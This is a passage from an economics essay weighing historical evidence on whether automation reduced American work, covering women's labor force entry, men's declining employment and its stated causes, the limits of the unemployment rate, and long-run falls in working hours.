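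Women have recently taken most of the new jobs, which might look like a return of the earlier trend. Konczal (2026) calculated in *Why Are Women Over 100% of Jobs Gained Under Trump's Second Term?* that men's payroll jobs fell by 6,000 between December 2024 and August 2026, while total jobs grew by 759,000. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Who runs the labor market?* that women accounted for 98 percent of the gain in August alone. Baker put their share at 84.6 percent for the year to November.

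The cause this time is the kind of work employers are hiring for. Private education and health services, where 77 percent of workers are women, added 1,029,000 jobs over Konczal's period, more than the net gain for the whole economy. Women took a far more ordinary 53 percent of new jobs in 2023 and 2024. Women have not been joining the labor force in greater numbers, either. The National Women's Law Center's *July Jobs Report* (2026) calculated that the number of women in it had fallen by 845,000 since January. The job and labor force figures come from different surveys, so they can diverge. Konczal attributes the losses elsewhere to federal job cuts and tariffs, so the flat number of jobs held by men is weak evidence about AI.

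### The typing pool

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, sees women's entry into paid work as evidence for the argument from history. In Chicago Booth's *History Offers a Reassuring Message on Automation*, he describes the typing pools of the 1950s and 1960s, where women retyped documents with carbon paper. Copiers, fax machines, word processors and personal computers took over that work, and other machines replaced women who ran telephone switchboards or adding machines. The female labor force still grew from 20 million to 75 million, and women's wages rose relative to men's. Someone in 1970 who knew that these jobs would disappear and that millions more women were about to look for work would have made a gloomy forecast.

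Cochrane anticipates the objection that women replaced men. He accepts that the decline in men's participation is large and worrying, but replies that women's participation rose by more and that the male labor force also grew, from 45 million to 82 million. He adds that even if women had moved in as men moved out, this would only show that we cannot predict employment by listing the jobs that machines threaten.

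The growth in the number of men in the labor force mostly reflects population growth. His comparison of participation rates is stronger, but it depends on the dates. He gives a rise from under 35 to 60 percent for women and a fall from 87.5 to 70 percent for men, which he calls 15 points but is 17.5. These figures start around 1950, two decades before his imaginary forecaster. Starting in 1970 supports his argument through 2000, when women's participation had risen by 16.6 points and men's had fallen by only 4.9. By 2025, women's gain since 1970 was 14.0 points and men's loss was 11.9. Because the two sexes are nearly equal in number, these changes almost cancel out in the overall rate, although retirement has lowered both rates since 2000.

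The employment ratios up to 2000 support his reply to the objection. Between 1950 and 2000, rising employment among women added 13.2 points to the overall ratio, and falling employment among men subtracted 4.9. Even if women had taken every job that men gave up, more than 60 percent of the increase in women's employment would still have come from additional jobs.

His last point is a good reason to distrust forecasts that count threatened occupations, whether they predict heavy losses or none, but it helps the argument from history less. If men had left paid work as fast as women entered it, the amount of work available relative to the population would not have grown, and the typists' success would not show whether machines had reduced it.

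### Whether women's entry reduced men's employment

The shift-share calculation treats men's and women's employment as independent, but each probably affected the other. According to Kenworthy, women's entry could have lowered men's employment because women competed with men for some jobs and because a man whose wife or partner has a paycheck can more easily do without his own. Winship adds that women with better opportunities had less need to marry, and that single men work less than married men. Men may also have left work for other reasons, including disability benefits and a shortage of good jobs, which need separate treatment.

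The adjusted ratio depends on how much women's entry into paid work reduced men's employment. The figure of 51.1 percent for 2000 assumes that men's employment would have fallen just as far if women's ratio had stayed at 32.0 percent. If women's entry caused the whole fall, men's ratio would have stayed at 82.0 percent without it, and the overall ratio in 2000 would have been 56.0 percent, almost exactly its 1950 level. Without women's entry, the ratio in 2000 would therefore have been between 51.1 and 56.0 percent, which is no higher than in 1950.

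### How much of women's entry technology caused

Holding women's employment at its 1950 level is the right adjustment only if women entered paid work for reasons unrelated to technology. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this assumption in *Technological Unemployment*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, where he attributed women's entry to "unrelated cultural trends" and then studied only men. If machines helped bring women into paid work, however, subtracting all of their entry also subtracts some of automation's benefit.

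Two of the causes Winship lists, household appliances and prepared foods, depend directly on machines and cut the time that cooking and cleaning took. He also cites rising incomes, which helped families pay for childcare and the other costs of having two earners, and the birth control pill, which let women plan careers. Between 1959 and 1979, hours of paid work rose particularly sharply (84 percent) among married mothers, who had the most housework. But the pill and more affordable childcare would also have affected mothers most, so this pattern doesn't isolate the effect of appliances.

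Office technology also increased the demand for women's work. According to Deming and colleagues, clerical and administrative jobs grew rapidly between 1940 and 1970, and the share of women working in them rose substantially in the 1950s and 1960s. They cite research by Autor and others that linked patents to occupations and found that, between 1940 and 1980, many inventions made office clerks more productive and created new tasks for them, while inventions that affected production workers more often replaced labor. Office machines also created the typing pools that later machines eliminated.

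Restoring all of women's entry raises the 2000 ratio from 51.1 to 64.4 percent, or by 13.3 points. Returning to the 1950 level takes 5.0 points, about 37 percent of that increase. The adjusted ratio therefore rose between 1950 and 2000 if technology caused more than about 37 percent of women's entry, and fell if it caused less. Winship does not estimate the share that each of his causes explains, so his evidence does not show whether the ratio rose or fell.

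If household appliances caused much of women's entry into paid work, then machines in the home increased paid employment. This is not evidence about machines that take over paid work, because a washing machine frees time for paid work but replaces few paid workers, apart from laundresses and domestic servants. Office machines are more relevant because they changed the demand for paid labor.

Automation could also have raised the employment ratio by harming families, if machines cut factory workers' pay and their wives took jobs to make up the loss. Hardship probably did push some women into work, but Winship's data count against it as the main explanation, because wives' working hours rose most where hardship was least likely. Between 1959 and 1979, hours rose by 123 percent among the wives of college graduates and 59 percent among the wives of men with no more than a high school education.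 Between 1979 and 2000, they rose by 55 percent among women married to the highest-earning fifth of men and 24 percent among those married to the lowest-earning fifth.

### Work that the statistics missed

Official figures also exaggerate how much women's employment rose over the whole century, because early censuses missed much of the work women did. The economic historian Claudia Goldin, among others, has documented that enumerators often recorded no occupation for wives who worked on family farms, took in boarders or sewed at home for pay. Many of these women would count as employed under the household survey's rules.

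A modest undercount of working women could remove the early part of the rise. Winship reports that about 24 to 25 percent of women had jobs in 1910 and again in 1930, and 34 percent in 1960. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1910 census missed the jobs of one in ten of all women. The true share would have been about 35 percent, no lower than in 1960, and the 1910 employment ratio for men and women combined would have been about 5 points higher than the official figure. This weakens the claim, which Autor relied on, that the employment ratio rose over the twentieth century. It has little effect on the calculations from 1950, since by then the household survey was asking about every member's work.

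Britain may have had a similar pattern earlier. If Shaw-Taylor is right that women's participation fell during industrialization, between 1760 and 1851, some of the later rise in women's paid work reversed that fall.

Growth in paid employment also overstates growth in work because much of the work women took up in the market replaced unpaid work at home. If two mothers who each look after their own children all day hire each other as childminders at the same wage, the number of people with jobs rises by two, although between them they still care for the same children for the same number of hours. Few families made so direct a swap, but many women took paid jobs and then bought meals, cleaning and childcare that they had once provided themselves. Kenworthy expects this to continue, with richer households paying others to cook, clean and look after relatives.

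The new jobs still matter to the argument from history, since a paid job gives a woman an income of her own and unpaid work does not. But surveys never counted housework as a job, so they recorded no job losses when appliances and factory-made food took it over, only the gains when the same women found paid work. Automation of paid work does appear as a loss, because a machine that replaces a typist removes a job from the figures before she finds another.

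## Counting the people who stopped looking for work

The long decline in men's employment does not show in the combined employment ratio because women's entry into paid work offset it. The decline also barely shows in the unemployment rate, because many of the men without jobs stopped looking for work.

### Caplan's test

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a test on Econlib (2019) for people who worry that technology causes unemployment. He asks them to draw a graph from 1948 to the present, sketch how they think the level of technology changed, and only then look up the unemployment rate for the same years. Caplan argues that the two lines would look much alike if technology were an important cause of unemployment. Anyone who thinks the speed of technological change matters more than its level can sketch that instead.

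Unemployment averaged 3.8 percent in 1948 and stood at 4.0 percent in November 2026, although technology advanced enormously in between. This rules out the theory that workers who lose their jobs to machines keep looking for work and never find it. If machines had added a quarter of one percent of the labor force to the unemployed each year since 1948, and none of those people had found other jobs, the rate would now be above 20 percent.

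The evidence doesn't support the claim about speed either. According to Winship's article in Fusion Magazine, output per hour grew by 2.6 percent a year between 1959 and 1969 and by 1.6 percent a year over the next half century. Yet unemployment was generally lower in the 1960s, when growth was faster, than in the 1970s and 1980s.

But unemployment could have stayed in the same range even if automation had done serious harm. Suppose a town has 100 adults, of whom 60 have jobs and 3 are looking for one, so the unemployment rate is 3 out of 63, or 4.8 percent. Machines then eliminate 6 jobs. If all 6 workers look for new ones, the rate rises to 14.3 percent (9 out of 63). If all 6 stop looking, it rises only to 5.3 percent (3 out of 57).

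Something similar happened to American men. In Kenworthy's figures, the share of prime-age men with jobs fell from about 94 percent in the 1950s and 1960s to 86 percent in 2023. A reader who replied to Caplan pointed out that these men's participation rate had also fallen, from 97 percent in 1960 to about 89 percent. Together, these figures imply that their unemployment rate rose only from 3.1 percent (3 ÷ 97) to 3.4 percent (3 ÷ 89), while the share without a job more than doubled, from 6 to 14 percent. If 97 percent of them had still been in the labor force in 2023, and the same share had jobs, their unemployment rate would have been about 11 percent.

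Wages can also fall. Another of Caplan's readers argued that there is plenty of work for the unemployed if they "bid down the price of labor". If a typist loses a job paying $25 an hour and accepts one at $18, the unemployment rate stays the same and her loss appears only in pay statistics. A minimum wage limits this adjustment, because employers cannot legally pay less than the minimum even when someone's work is worth less to them.

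Central banks also push unemployment back toward a normal level. Xinhua notes that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, watches the jobless rate closely when it sets interest rates. When unemployment is high, the Federal Reserve can cut rates, which encourages borrowing and spending and leads employers to hire. When unemployment is so low that inflation picks up, it can raise them. A steady unemployment rate is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs machines eliminated, just as the indoor temperature of a house with a working thermostat is a poor guide to the weather. Policy works slowly and imperfectly, as the long recovery from the 2007–2009 recession showed, but over 78 years it has had time to offset a great deal of job loss.

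A central bank that relies on the unemployment rate can also mistake a shrinking labor force for a strong economy. After the November 2026 report, Rainey quoted Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, who called the figures "awesomely strong" and thought the economy was at or very near full employment. The labor force had shrunk by a million in a year. Weinberg may be right, since much of that decline came from retirement and lower immigration. But the unemployment rate would have been just as low if AI had discouraged the same number of people from looking for work.

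Another reader objected that Caplan's test has no valid counterfactual, and this is its basic weakness. We would expect a flat line if automation harmed nobody, but also if it lowered wages and drove some people out of the labor force.

### Unemployment before 1940

Caplan's graph begins in 1948. A longer American record has to rely on reconstructed figures, because the household survey began only in 1940. The economist Stanley Lebergott produced the standard series, starting in 1890. For most years he had no count of the unemployed, so he estimated the labor force by drawing a fairly smooth path between censuses taken every ten years, estimated employment from industry records, and treated the difference as unemployment.

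This method is very sensitive to small errors because unemployment is a small difference between two large numbers. If the labor force is 100 million and 95 million people have jobs, overestimating employment by 1 percent lowers the estimated unemployment rate from 5 percent to about 4 percent.

In 1986 Christina Romer argued that Lebergott's assumptions exaggerated the swings in unemployment between good and bad years. He had assumed that the labor force grew smoothly through slumps, when some people would have stopped looking for work, and that employment in several industries moved in proportion to output. For 1894, a depression year, she estimated unemployment at about 12 percent, compared with Lebergott's estimate of about 18 percent. Michael Darby had objected in 1976 that the series counted people on federal work relief in the 1930s as unemployed. Counting them as employed lowers the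 1936 rate from about 17 percent to about 10 percent.

None of these revisions produces a long upward trend in unemployment, so they don't support the theory that Caplan's test rules out. But they make comparisons between unemployment rates before and after 1940 unreliable. Lebergott's series counts someone who gave up looking for work in 1894 as unemployed, while today's statistics would put the same person outside the labor force, so the change in definition alone makes the modern record look better.

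### Why men stopped working

The unemployment rate cannot show whether automation pushed men out of work, so we need other evidence about the men who left. Winship uses an annual supplement to the household survey that asks people who did not work why. Between 1967 and 2019, 41 percent of the decline in prime-age men's employment came from men who said they were ill or disabled. Another 15 percent came from men in school, 14 percent from men looking after home and family, and 10 percent from early retirement. Only 12 percent came from men who said they could not find a job. Among men of all ages, retirement explained 59 percent of the decline between 1967 and 2000.

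Winship attributes most of this to the country's growing wealth. Social Security, the federal pension program, made it easier to stop working in old age, and the share of men over 59 with a job fell from 55 percent in 1959 to 39 percent in 1979. Disability benefits also became more generous and easier to get in the 1970s, and by 1980 they typically replaced 70 percent of a worker's previous earnings. Health does not seem to have worsened, since the share of adults with a long-term condition that limited their activities stayed at about 9 percent from 1967 to 2000. But the share of these adults who had jobs fell from 48 to 38 percent, and their likelihood of receiving federal disability benefits roughly tripled.

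Winship also emphasizes marriage. In 1979, 96 percent of married prime-age men worked at some point in the year, compared with 86 percent of single men. Between 1960 and 1980, the married share of prime-age men fell from 84 to 75 percent. If marriage itself caused the whole 10-point gap in employment, that 9-point fall would have lowered employment by about 0.9 points. Some of the gap probably exists because men without steady jobs find it harder to marry, so 0.9 points is better read as an upper estimate.

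The rival explanation is that employers wanted fewer men without degrees. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a research group, reports that since 1976 participation among prime-age men has fallen by about 3 points for college graduates, 6 points for men with some college and 8 points for those with a high school education or less. Fortune (2026) reports that, after inflation, the weekly earnings of men without degrees have fallen by 17 percent since 1980, while those of college-educated men have risen by 20 percent. It cites a 2022 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, which found that the fall in earnings accounted for 44 percent of the increase in the rate at which prime-age men without degrees left the labor force. The study attributed part of this effect to the men's loss of status relative to better-educated men of the same age.

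Winship finds much smaller differences by education. Between 1979 and 2000, employment fell only slightly more among prime-age men with no more than a high school education than among graduates. One possible reason is that he counts a man as working if he had a job at any time in the year, so men who move in and out of work hardly affect his figures. The share of prime-age men with at most a high school education also fell, from 73 percent in 1967 to 44 percent in 2000. Those who remain in that group are probably more disadvantaged on average, so its fall in employment overstates the fall for a group whose makeup stayed the same. Scott Alexander raised this problem in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Technological Unemployment*, and reported being told that adjusting for it hardly changed the conclusions.

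Wages are the best evidence for choosing between the two explanations. If men had preferred other uses of their time, employers would have competed for those still willing to work, and pay should have risen. If employers wanted fewer men, pay and employment should have fallen together. Winship's own figures show that the hourly pay of the worst-paid quarter of prime-age men fell to a low of 12 to 13 percent below its 1973 level and did not recover until 2001.

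Winship offers two replies. First, disabled men's employment also fell in periods when low-paid men's wages were rising, such as the late 1990s, so falling wages cannot be the whole cause. Second, he suggests that employers once paid many men more than their work was worth, because of a norm that a husband should support a family on one income, and that men's pay stagnated or fell as this norm weakened. The first reply is a good one, although benefits were becoming more attractive over much of the same period, and Winship concedes that the effects of wages and benefits are hard to separate. The second is more speculative. His main evidence is that women's wages grew much faster than men's, which would also happen if demand shifted away from the jobs men usually held.

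### Whether the stated reasons hide lost jobs

Alexander doubted that men's answers to the survey reveal why they left the labor force. In his earlier post on Slate Star Codex, he imagines a car worker in West Virginia with a bad back, who can keep working because his foreman gives him easy shifts when the pain flares up. Then the factory closes, and the only job nearby is as a home health aide, which pays half as much and requires constant bending. He applies for disability benefits instead. If he cannot get them, he might retire early on very little money, enroll in a retraining course, or stay at home with the children while his wife works. The survey would then classify him as disabled, retired, a student or a homemaker, without recording that he stopped working because the factory closed.

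Alexander cites a survey in which 96 percent of people on disability benefits said they were out of work because of a health problem, but 46 percent also said there were no good jobs available. Some may also have a reason to say they don't want a job. One of his readers described a friend with a serious mental illness who recovered on medication but stayed out of work, because by taking a job he could have lost the health coverage that paid for the medication.

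Evidence about trade supports the idea that job losses lead to disability claims. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, cite a study of people who in 1991 worked in manufacturing industries that later faced growing imports from China. These workers became more likely to receive disability benefits than workers in less exposed industries. Such workers may really be ill, but whether they leave the labor force depends on losing the job.

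Disability benefits alone also seem to explain much less than the 41 percent of men's decline that involves disability. Abraham and Kearney report that President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers assumed that 26 percent of prime-age men receiving the main disability benefit would have worked without it. The Council calculated that their return to work would have reversed only about 0.5 points of the 7.5-point fall in prime-age men's participation between 1967 and 2014. Most of the others would have been out of work anyway, because of their health, their preferences or a lack of suitable jobs.

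Winship tested the idea that disability claims conceal unemployment. If men who once would have said they couldn't find work were now claiming disability, then disability should have grown as a share of the two answers combined. Its share fell during the 1970s and 1980s, when the pay of the worst-paid men was also falling, which is evidence against a large shift from one answer to the other in those decades. But it fell because the number of men who couldn't find work grew proportionally faster than the number who said they were disabled, and that is not a sign of strong demand for workers. Winship also found that men who said they wanted a job accounted for only about a quarter of the increase between 1969 and 2014 in prime-age men who were jobless for a full year.

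Alexander proposed a rough compromise. He assumed that half of the increase in disability, and a quarter of the increase in schooling, homemaking and early retirement, was really due to trouble finding work. He estimated that this would explain about 3 points of a 10-point fall in prime-age men's participation, and he could think of no reasonable assumptions that would explain more than half. Applying his fractions to Winship's shares for 1967 to 2019 gives a somewhat higher result:

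| Stated reason | Share of decline | Fraction counted as lost work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness or disability | 41% | 1/2 | 20.5% |
| School | 15% | 1/4 | 3.8% |
| Home and family | 14% | 1/4 | 3.5% |
| Early retirement | 10% | 1/4 | 2.5% |
| Could not find work | 12% | all | 12.0% |
| Total | 92% | | 42.3% |

Weak demand for labor would then account for between 12 percent of the decline, if we take every answer at face value, and about 42 percent. The employment rate of prime-age men fell by about 8 percentage points from the 1950s and 1960s to 2023, so weak demand would explain roughly 1 to 3.4 of those points. The fractions are Alexander's guesses, and the two periods do not match exactly. Alexander concluded, with 70 percent confidence, that technological unemployment was no greater than in earlier eras, though he thought machines were pushing some people into worse jobs.

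### The fall in employment from 1999 to 2018

Abraham and Kearney reviewed the evidence for a later and better-documented period. Between 1999 and 2018 the American employment-to-population ratio fell from 64.3 to 60.4 percent, or by 3.8 points before rounding. Men's ratio fell by 5.3 points and women's by 2.5. The changes differed greatly by age:

| Age | Employed in 1999 | Employed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
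| 16–24 | 59.0% | 50.5% |
| 25–34 | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| 35–44 | 82.3% | 80.4% |
| 45–54 | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| 55–64 | 57.7% | 63.1% |
| 65 and over | 11.9% | 18.9% |

They split the fall with a shift-share decomposition, first by age and sex, then by age, sex and education. They weight the changes by 1999 values, which leaves a remainder. The remainder is positive because the population shifted toward groups whose employment was rising.

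| Contribution to the change, in points | By age and sex | With education |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the sizes of groups | −3.8 | −2.6 |
| Lower employment at ages 16–54 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Higher employment at 55 and over | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| Remainder | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total (rounded) | −3.8 | −3.8 |

The first row of the first column shows the effect of aging alone. If every group had kept its 1999 employment rate, the growing number of older people would have lowered the ratio by 3.8 points, exactly the fall that occurred. But employment also dropped by 2.7 points among people under 55. That decline is easy to miss because older people were working more, which offset it in the total.

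Adjusting for education makes the decline under 55 larger, because the population was becoming better educated and people with more education are more likely to work. That should have raised the ratio and partly offset the effect of aging. Students aged 16 to 24 (1.0 point) and people aged 25 to 54 with a high school diploma or some college (1.5 points) account for most of the fall among people under 55.

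To rank the possible causes, Abraham and Kearney multiplied the most credible estimate of each cause's effect on employment by how much that cause had changed since 1999.

| Cause | Jobs or workers lost by 2018 | Effect on the ratio, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from China | 2.37 million | −0.92 |
| Industrial robots | 1.1 million | −0.43 |
| Disability benefits | 0.44 million | −0.17 |
| More people with prison records | 0.31 million | −0.12 |
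| Higher minimum wages | – | −0.10 |

The figure for Chinese imports comes from a study covering 1999 to 2011. Abraham and Kearney chose not to extend it in line with later imports, which would have given more than 3.1 million lost jobs, because newer research found no net effect on employment after 2007. The figure for robots is about 200,000 additional machines multiplied by 5.6, the number of workers each one displaces according to an estimate from comparisons between local labor markets. It covers only industrial robots, not all automation.

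Abraham and Kearney first calculated how many people would have received benefits from the main disability program in 2018 if the share of each age group receiving them had not changed. The actual number was 1.32 million higher. They then used a study of borderline applicants, whose approval depended on whether they got a strict or a lenient examiner. Without benefits, these applicants' employment rate two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher. Applying the study's results by age gives about 256,000 lost workers, and a similar calculation for veterans' benefits adds 183,000.

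They judged the effects of immigration, food assistance, public health insurance, tax credits for low earners and the lack of family leave to be about zero. They found too little evidence to estimate the effects of child care, video games, social norms, opioids, occupational licensing and several barriers to changing jobs.

The five estimates add up to 1.74 points, or between 54 and 64 percent of the decline among people under 55, depending on whether the calculation allows for education. Much of the decline therefore remains unexplained. Abraham and Kearney note that fewer workers displaced by trade would have left the labor force if disability benefits had not existed, so some of the lost workers could belong in two rows of the table. Most of the underlying studies compare places or people, which makes national totals uncertain, and Abraham and Kearney are more confident about which causes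 were large than about the exact figures. Their ranking still puts weak demand well ahead of more generous benefits, which conflicts with Winship's emphasis for the years after 1999.

### Participation and employment in 2026

Men's employment has fallen. In April 2026, 64.1 percent of men aged 16 and over had jobs, compared with 66.3 percent in 2018 and 70.9 percent during the 1990s, according to Allwork.Space's *The U.S. Economy Keeps Adding Jobs That Men Aren’t Taking* (2026). The Daily Beast (2026) reported that one in three men was outside the labor force, the largest share on record apart from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Among men aged 20 and over, participation fell from 69.7 percent in January to 69.5 percent in May, according to FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026).

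Much of the long-run fall in men's labor force participation is due to aging, which the American Institute for Boys and Men estimates accounts for about 5 points. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about men's declining participation, a White House spokesperson replied that prime-age men's participation and employment were both higher than under President Biden.

Prime-age participation for men and women together has been high. The National Restaurant Association (2026) put it at 83.8 percent in March, close to January's 84.0 percent, the highest since March 2001. It fell sharply in June, but only to a level consistent with recent years, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026). This recovery is evidence that many people who left work in earlier decades, or younger people like them, will take jobs when employers want them.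 The Economic Policy Institute, which focuses on low- and middle-income workers, therefore argues that willing workers need strong demand to have a chance of a job. The recovery also counts against the idea that machines had permanently removed the need for these workers.

Labor force participation is now weak among the young and the old. Greszler (2026), in *How Young Americans’ Declining Labor Force Participation Affects the Culture*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that the decline was mainly among young men. The National Restaurant Association also described young men as the most likely to be out of the labor force. Among people aged 55 and over, participation fell from 40.3 percent in February 2020 to 37.2 percent in March 2026. Older people had been working more for years before that.

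The fall among older people does not necessarily mean that anyone retired earlier. In 2018, people aged 55 to 64 were about 45 percent of all those aged 55 and over. Of this younger group, 63.1 percent had jobs, compared with 18.9 percent of people aged 65 and over, so the combined rate was about 39 percent. If the younger group's share had dropped to 40 percent, the combined rate would have fallen by about 2.2 points even if the rate within each group had stayed the same.

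According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the labor force participation rate for all adults fell from 62.4 percent in December 2025 to 61.8 percent in November 2026. The St. Louis Fed calculated in August that more than half of the year's decline up to then came from aging and a January correction to the population estimates, rather than from workers leaving.

### When schooling and retirement look like job loss

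Counting everyone without a job corrects the unemployment rate's main fault, which is that it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, but it can exaggerate the harm automation did. Men's employment ratio fell by 17 percentage points between 1950 and 2025, and part of that fall is due to more men being students or pensioners.

Young people show how hard it can be to tell why people stopped working. Between 1999 and 2018, the employment rate fell by 11.4 percentage points among 16- to 24-year-olds in school and by 2.1 points among those who were not. This suggests that students changed how they spend their time, and a student who gives up a summer job to study has not lost work to automation. But longer schooling explains only part of the decline. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds who worked at some point in the year fell from 55 percent in 1967 to 20 percent in 2019, while school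 enrollment at those ages rose only from 89 to 93 percent. The employment figures would look the same whether teenagers wanted these jobs less or employers offered fewer of them.

One of Alexander's readers argued more broadly that retirement and education absorbed workers whom machines had made unnecessary, so economists never recorded the change as unemployment. Before mass schooling and pensions, the reader said, most people worked from childhood until they no longer could, and industrialization allowed many of them to stop. Alexander replied that shorter working lives are a change in the supply of labor, and that calling them technological unemployment makes no more sense than calling women's entry into paid work "technological superemployment".

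His reply is right about people who chose to stop. A man who can afford to retire at 62 because machines made the country richer has gained from automation, although the employment ratio falls when he leaves. A man of the same age who loses his job, finds nothing comparable and calls himself retired has been harmed, and the ratio falls by the same amount. An analyst who excludes all retirees from the figures therefore misses the second man's loss, but including them all counts the first man's gain as a loss. Income is the most useful way to tell them apart, since only the second man's living standard fell when his job ended.

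## Turning jobs into hours worked

Even a count of everyone without a job leaves out how many hours each job involves. The average American worker put in about 53 hours a week in 1900 and under 38 in 2005. Over the same period, the share of people with jobs rose but hours of work per person fell, so whether work became scarcer depends on whether it is measured in jobs or hours.

### American hours since 1900

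These figures come from *A Century of Work and Leisure*, in which the economists Ramey and Francis (2009) tried to cover every kind of work. They used John Kendrick's industry-by-industry totals for the years up to 1958, and the household survey plus military records from 1959. Kendrick included unpaid work on family farms. He multiplied acreage and livestock by government estimates of how much adult male labor each acre and animal needed, then added 10 percent because he assumed that women and children worked more slowly. The farm hours for 1900 are therefore estimates of the labor that farms needed, not recorded hours.

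Several earlier writers had generalized from factories, where the average week in 1900 was between 53 and 59 hours. But factories employed only a fifth of workers. Government employees averaged 36 hours and farm workers 46, and together they made up 40 percent of the workforce.

Hours per worker fell by about 29 percent between 1900 and 2005. Hours per person fell much less, because the share of people aged 14 and over with a job rose from 55 to 64 percent:

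0.71 × (64 ÷ 55) ≈ 0.83

This implies a fall of about 17 percent, which agrees with the direct estimates of 27.7 hours of work a week per person in 1900 and 23.0 in 2005. The change differed greatly by age.

| Age | Weekly hours of work per person, 1900 | 2005 | Weekly hours of school per person, 1900 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | 20.7 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| 18–24 | 29.4 | 20.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
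| 25–54 | 29.6 | 31.3 | – | – |
| 55–64 | 26.8 | 23.1 | – | – |
| 65 and over | 19.3 | 4.2 | – | – |
| All aged 14 and over | 27.7 | 23.0 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

The total for prime-age adults hardly changed, because women's longer hours of paid work made up for a fall among men from 49.4 to 36.8 hours a week. Teenagers worked 17.8 fewer hours a week and spent 17.7 more hours in school. Among everyone aged 14 and over, work fell by 4.7 hours, and school took up about 1.9 of those. The figures by age are less certain before 1940, when the census first asked about hours. For earlier years, Ramey and Francis assumed that the ratio of each group's working week to the average was the same as in 1940.

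We can also restate the employment rate at constant hours. If everyone with a job in 2005 had worked a 53-hour week, a smaller share of the population could have supplied the same total:

64 × 38 ÷ 53 ≈ 46 percent

The employment rate rose by 9 percentage points over the century, but it fell from 55 to 46 percent if total hours worked are converted into jobs with the same hours as those in 1900.

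The same calculation works for 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 157.7 million Americans were at work in an average week that year, for an average of 38.3 hours each, or about 6.04 billion hours in total. At 53 hours a week, 114 million people could have supplied those hours, about 44 million fewer. This does not mean that shorter weeks created 44 million jobs, because total hours would not have stayed the same. People on 53-hour weeks get tired and produce less in each hour, and they have more pay to spend.

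The employment rate can also stay level while the amount of work falls. Winship reports in Fusion Magazine that hours of work per adult fell by 22 percent between 1915 and 1959, although the employment rate was 56 percent in both years. The whole decline came from people with jobs working shorter hours. Hours per adult later recovered and fell again, and by 2022 they were 23 percent lower than in 1900.

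Working hours have sometimes risen as automation spread. The economic historian Robert Whaples cites an estimate that annual hours of work in the United States rose by around 10 percent over the nineteenth century, partly because workers left farms, where work was seasonal. The factory week shortened, though, from about 69 hours in 1830 to 60 in 1890.

### Hours in other countries

The fall in hours is larger and steadier outside the United States. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) found that hours worked per inhabitant in 25 countries fell by about 0.46 percent a year between 1870 and 1998, a rate that halves hours in about 150 years. The earliest figures for every country except Britain are extrapolations. After 1950, however, hours per person of working age stayed roughly constant in the United States and Canada. Boppart and Krusell attribute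 this to a steep rise in the share of people with jobs, which offset the continued fall in hours per American worker.

The next table shows annual hours per worker since 1985. The 1985 and 2025 figures are both OECD data. The 1985 figures come from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) by JILPT, a Japanese research institute, and the 2025 figures come from Financial News (2026).

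| Country | 1985 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,598 | −24% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,332 | −20% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,498 | −9% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,533 | −5% |
| United States | 1,882 | 1,800 | −4% |

JILPT warns that countries use different sources and methods, so changes within each country are more reliable than comparisons of levels between countries. The averages also include part-time workers. When more people take part-time jobs, the employment rate rises and average hours fall, even if no full-time worker's week gets shorter. The OECD's record employment rate therefore includes many jobs with shorter hours than the jobs of 1985.

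### Two explanations for shorter hours

Hours could have fallen because workers grew richer and wanted more free time, or because employers needed less labor and people shared out what remained. John Maynard Keynes expected both in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that people would come to prefer spending their energy on things other than earning money. He also warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it, but he considered it temporary. He hoped that in the long run people would share the remaining work as widely as possible, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week.

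Higher pay can lead to shorter hours. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week, making $800, and her wage rises to $25. An hour off now costs her $25 instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she can now earn her old $800 in 32 hours, so she can afford more time off, which is the income effect. Her hours fall if the income effect is stronger. If she settles on 38 hours, for example, she earns $950 and has more money and more free time than before.

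Boppart and Krusell argue that the income effect has been slightly stronger than the substitution effect for well over a century. In their model, a number ν (nu) determines how people divide the gain from higher productivity. When productivity rises by a factor of γ, hours change by a factor of γ^(−ν) and consumption by a factor of γ^(1−ν). If ν is zero, people take the whole gain as goods and services. Ramey and Francis put American productivity in 2005 at 9.2 times its 1900 level, and hours per person at 0.83 times their 1900 level. Solving 9.2^(−ν) = 0.83 gives ν ≈ 0.08, so a small preference for leisure is enough to explain the fall in American hours. The model implies that consumption per person rose by a factor of about 7.6 over the same period.

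Autor estimates that an average worker in 2015 could earn the average American income of 1915 in about 17 weeks. That income was $633 a year, or $14,711 in 2015 dollars, and the average private nonfarm job paid $858 a week in 2015. A worker content with the living standard of 1915 could therefore have taken two-thirds of the year off, but hours of work per adult fell by only about a fifth. Autor infers that people chose to take only part of their rising incomes as leisure and the rest as goods. The comparison is rough because it relies on a price index that spans a century of new products.

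Keynes was therefore right that income would grow but wrong that working hours would fall so far. By 2005 American productivity had risen to 5.6 times its 1930 level, but Ramey and Francis estimate that leisure per person had grown by only 3 percent. They define leisure as the time left after paid work, school, housework, commuting and personal care. By this measure people aged 14 and over gained less than four hours of leisure a week between 1900 and 2005, and prime-age adults gained none.

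### Sharing out work during the Depression

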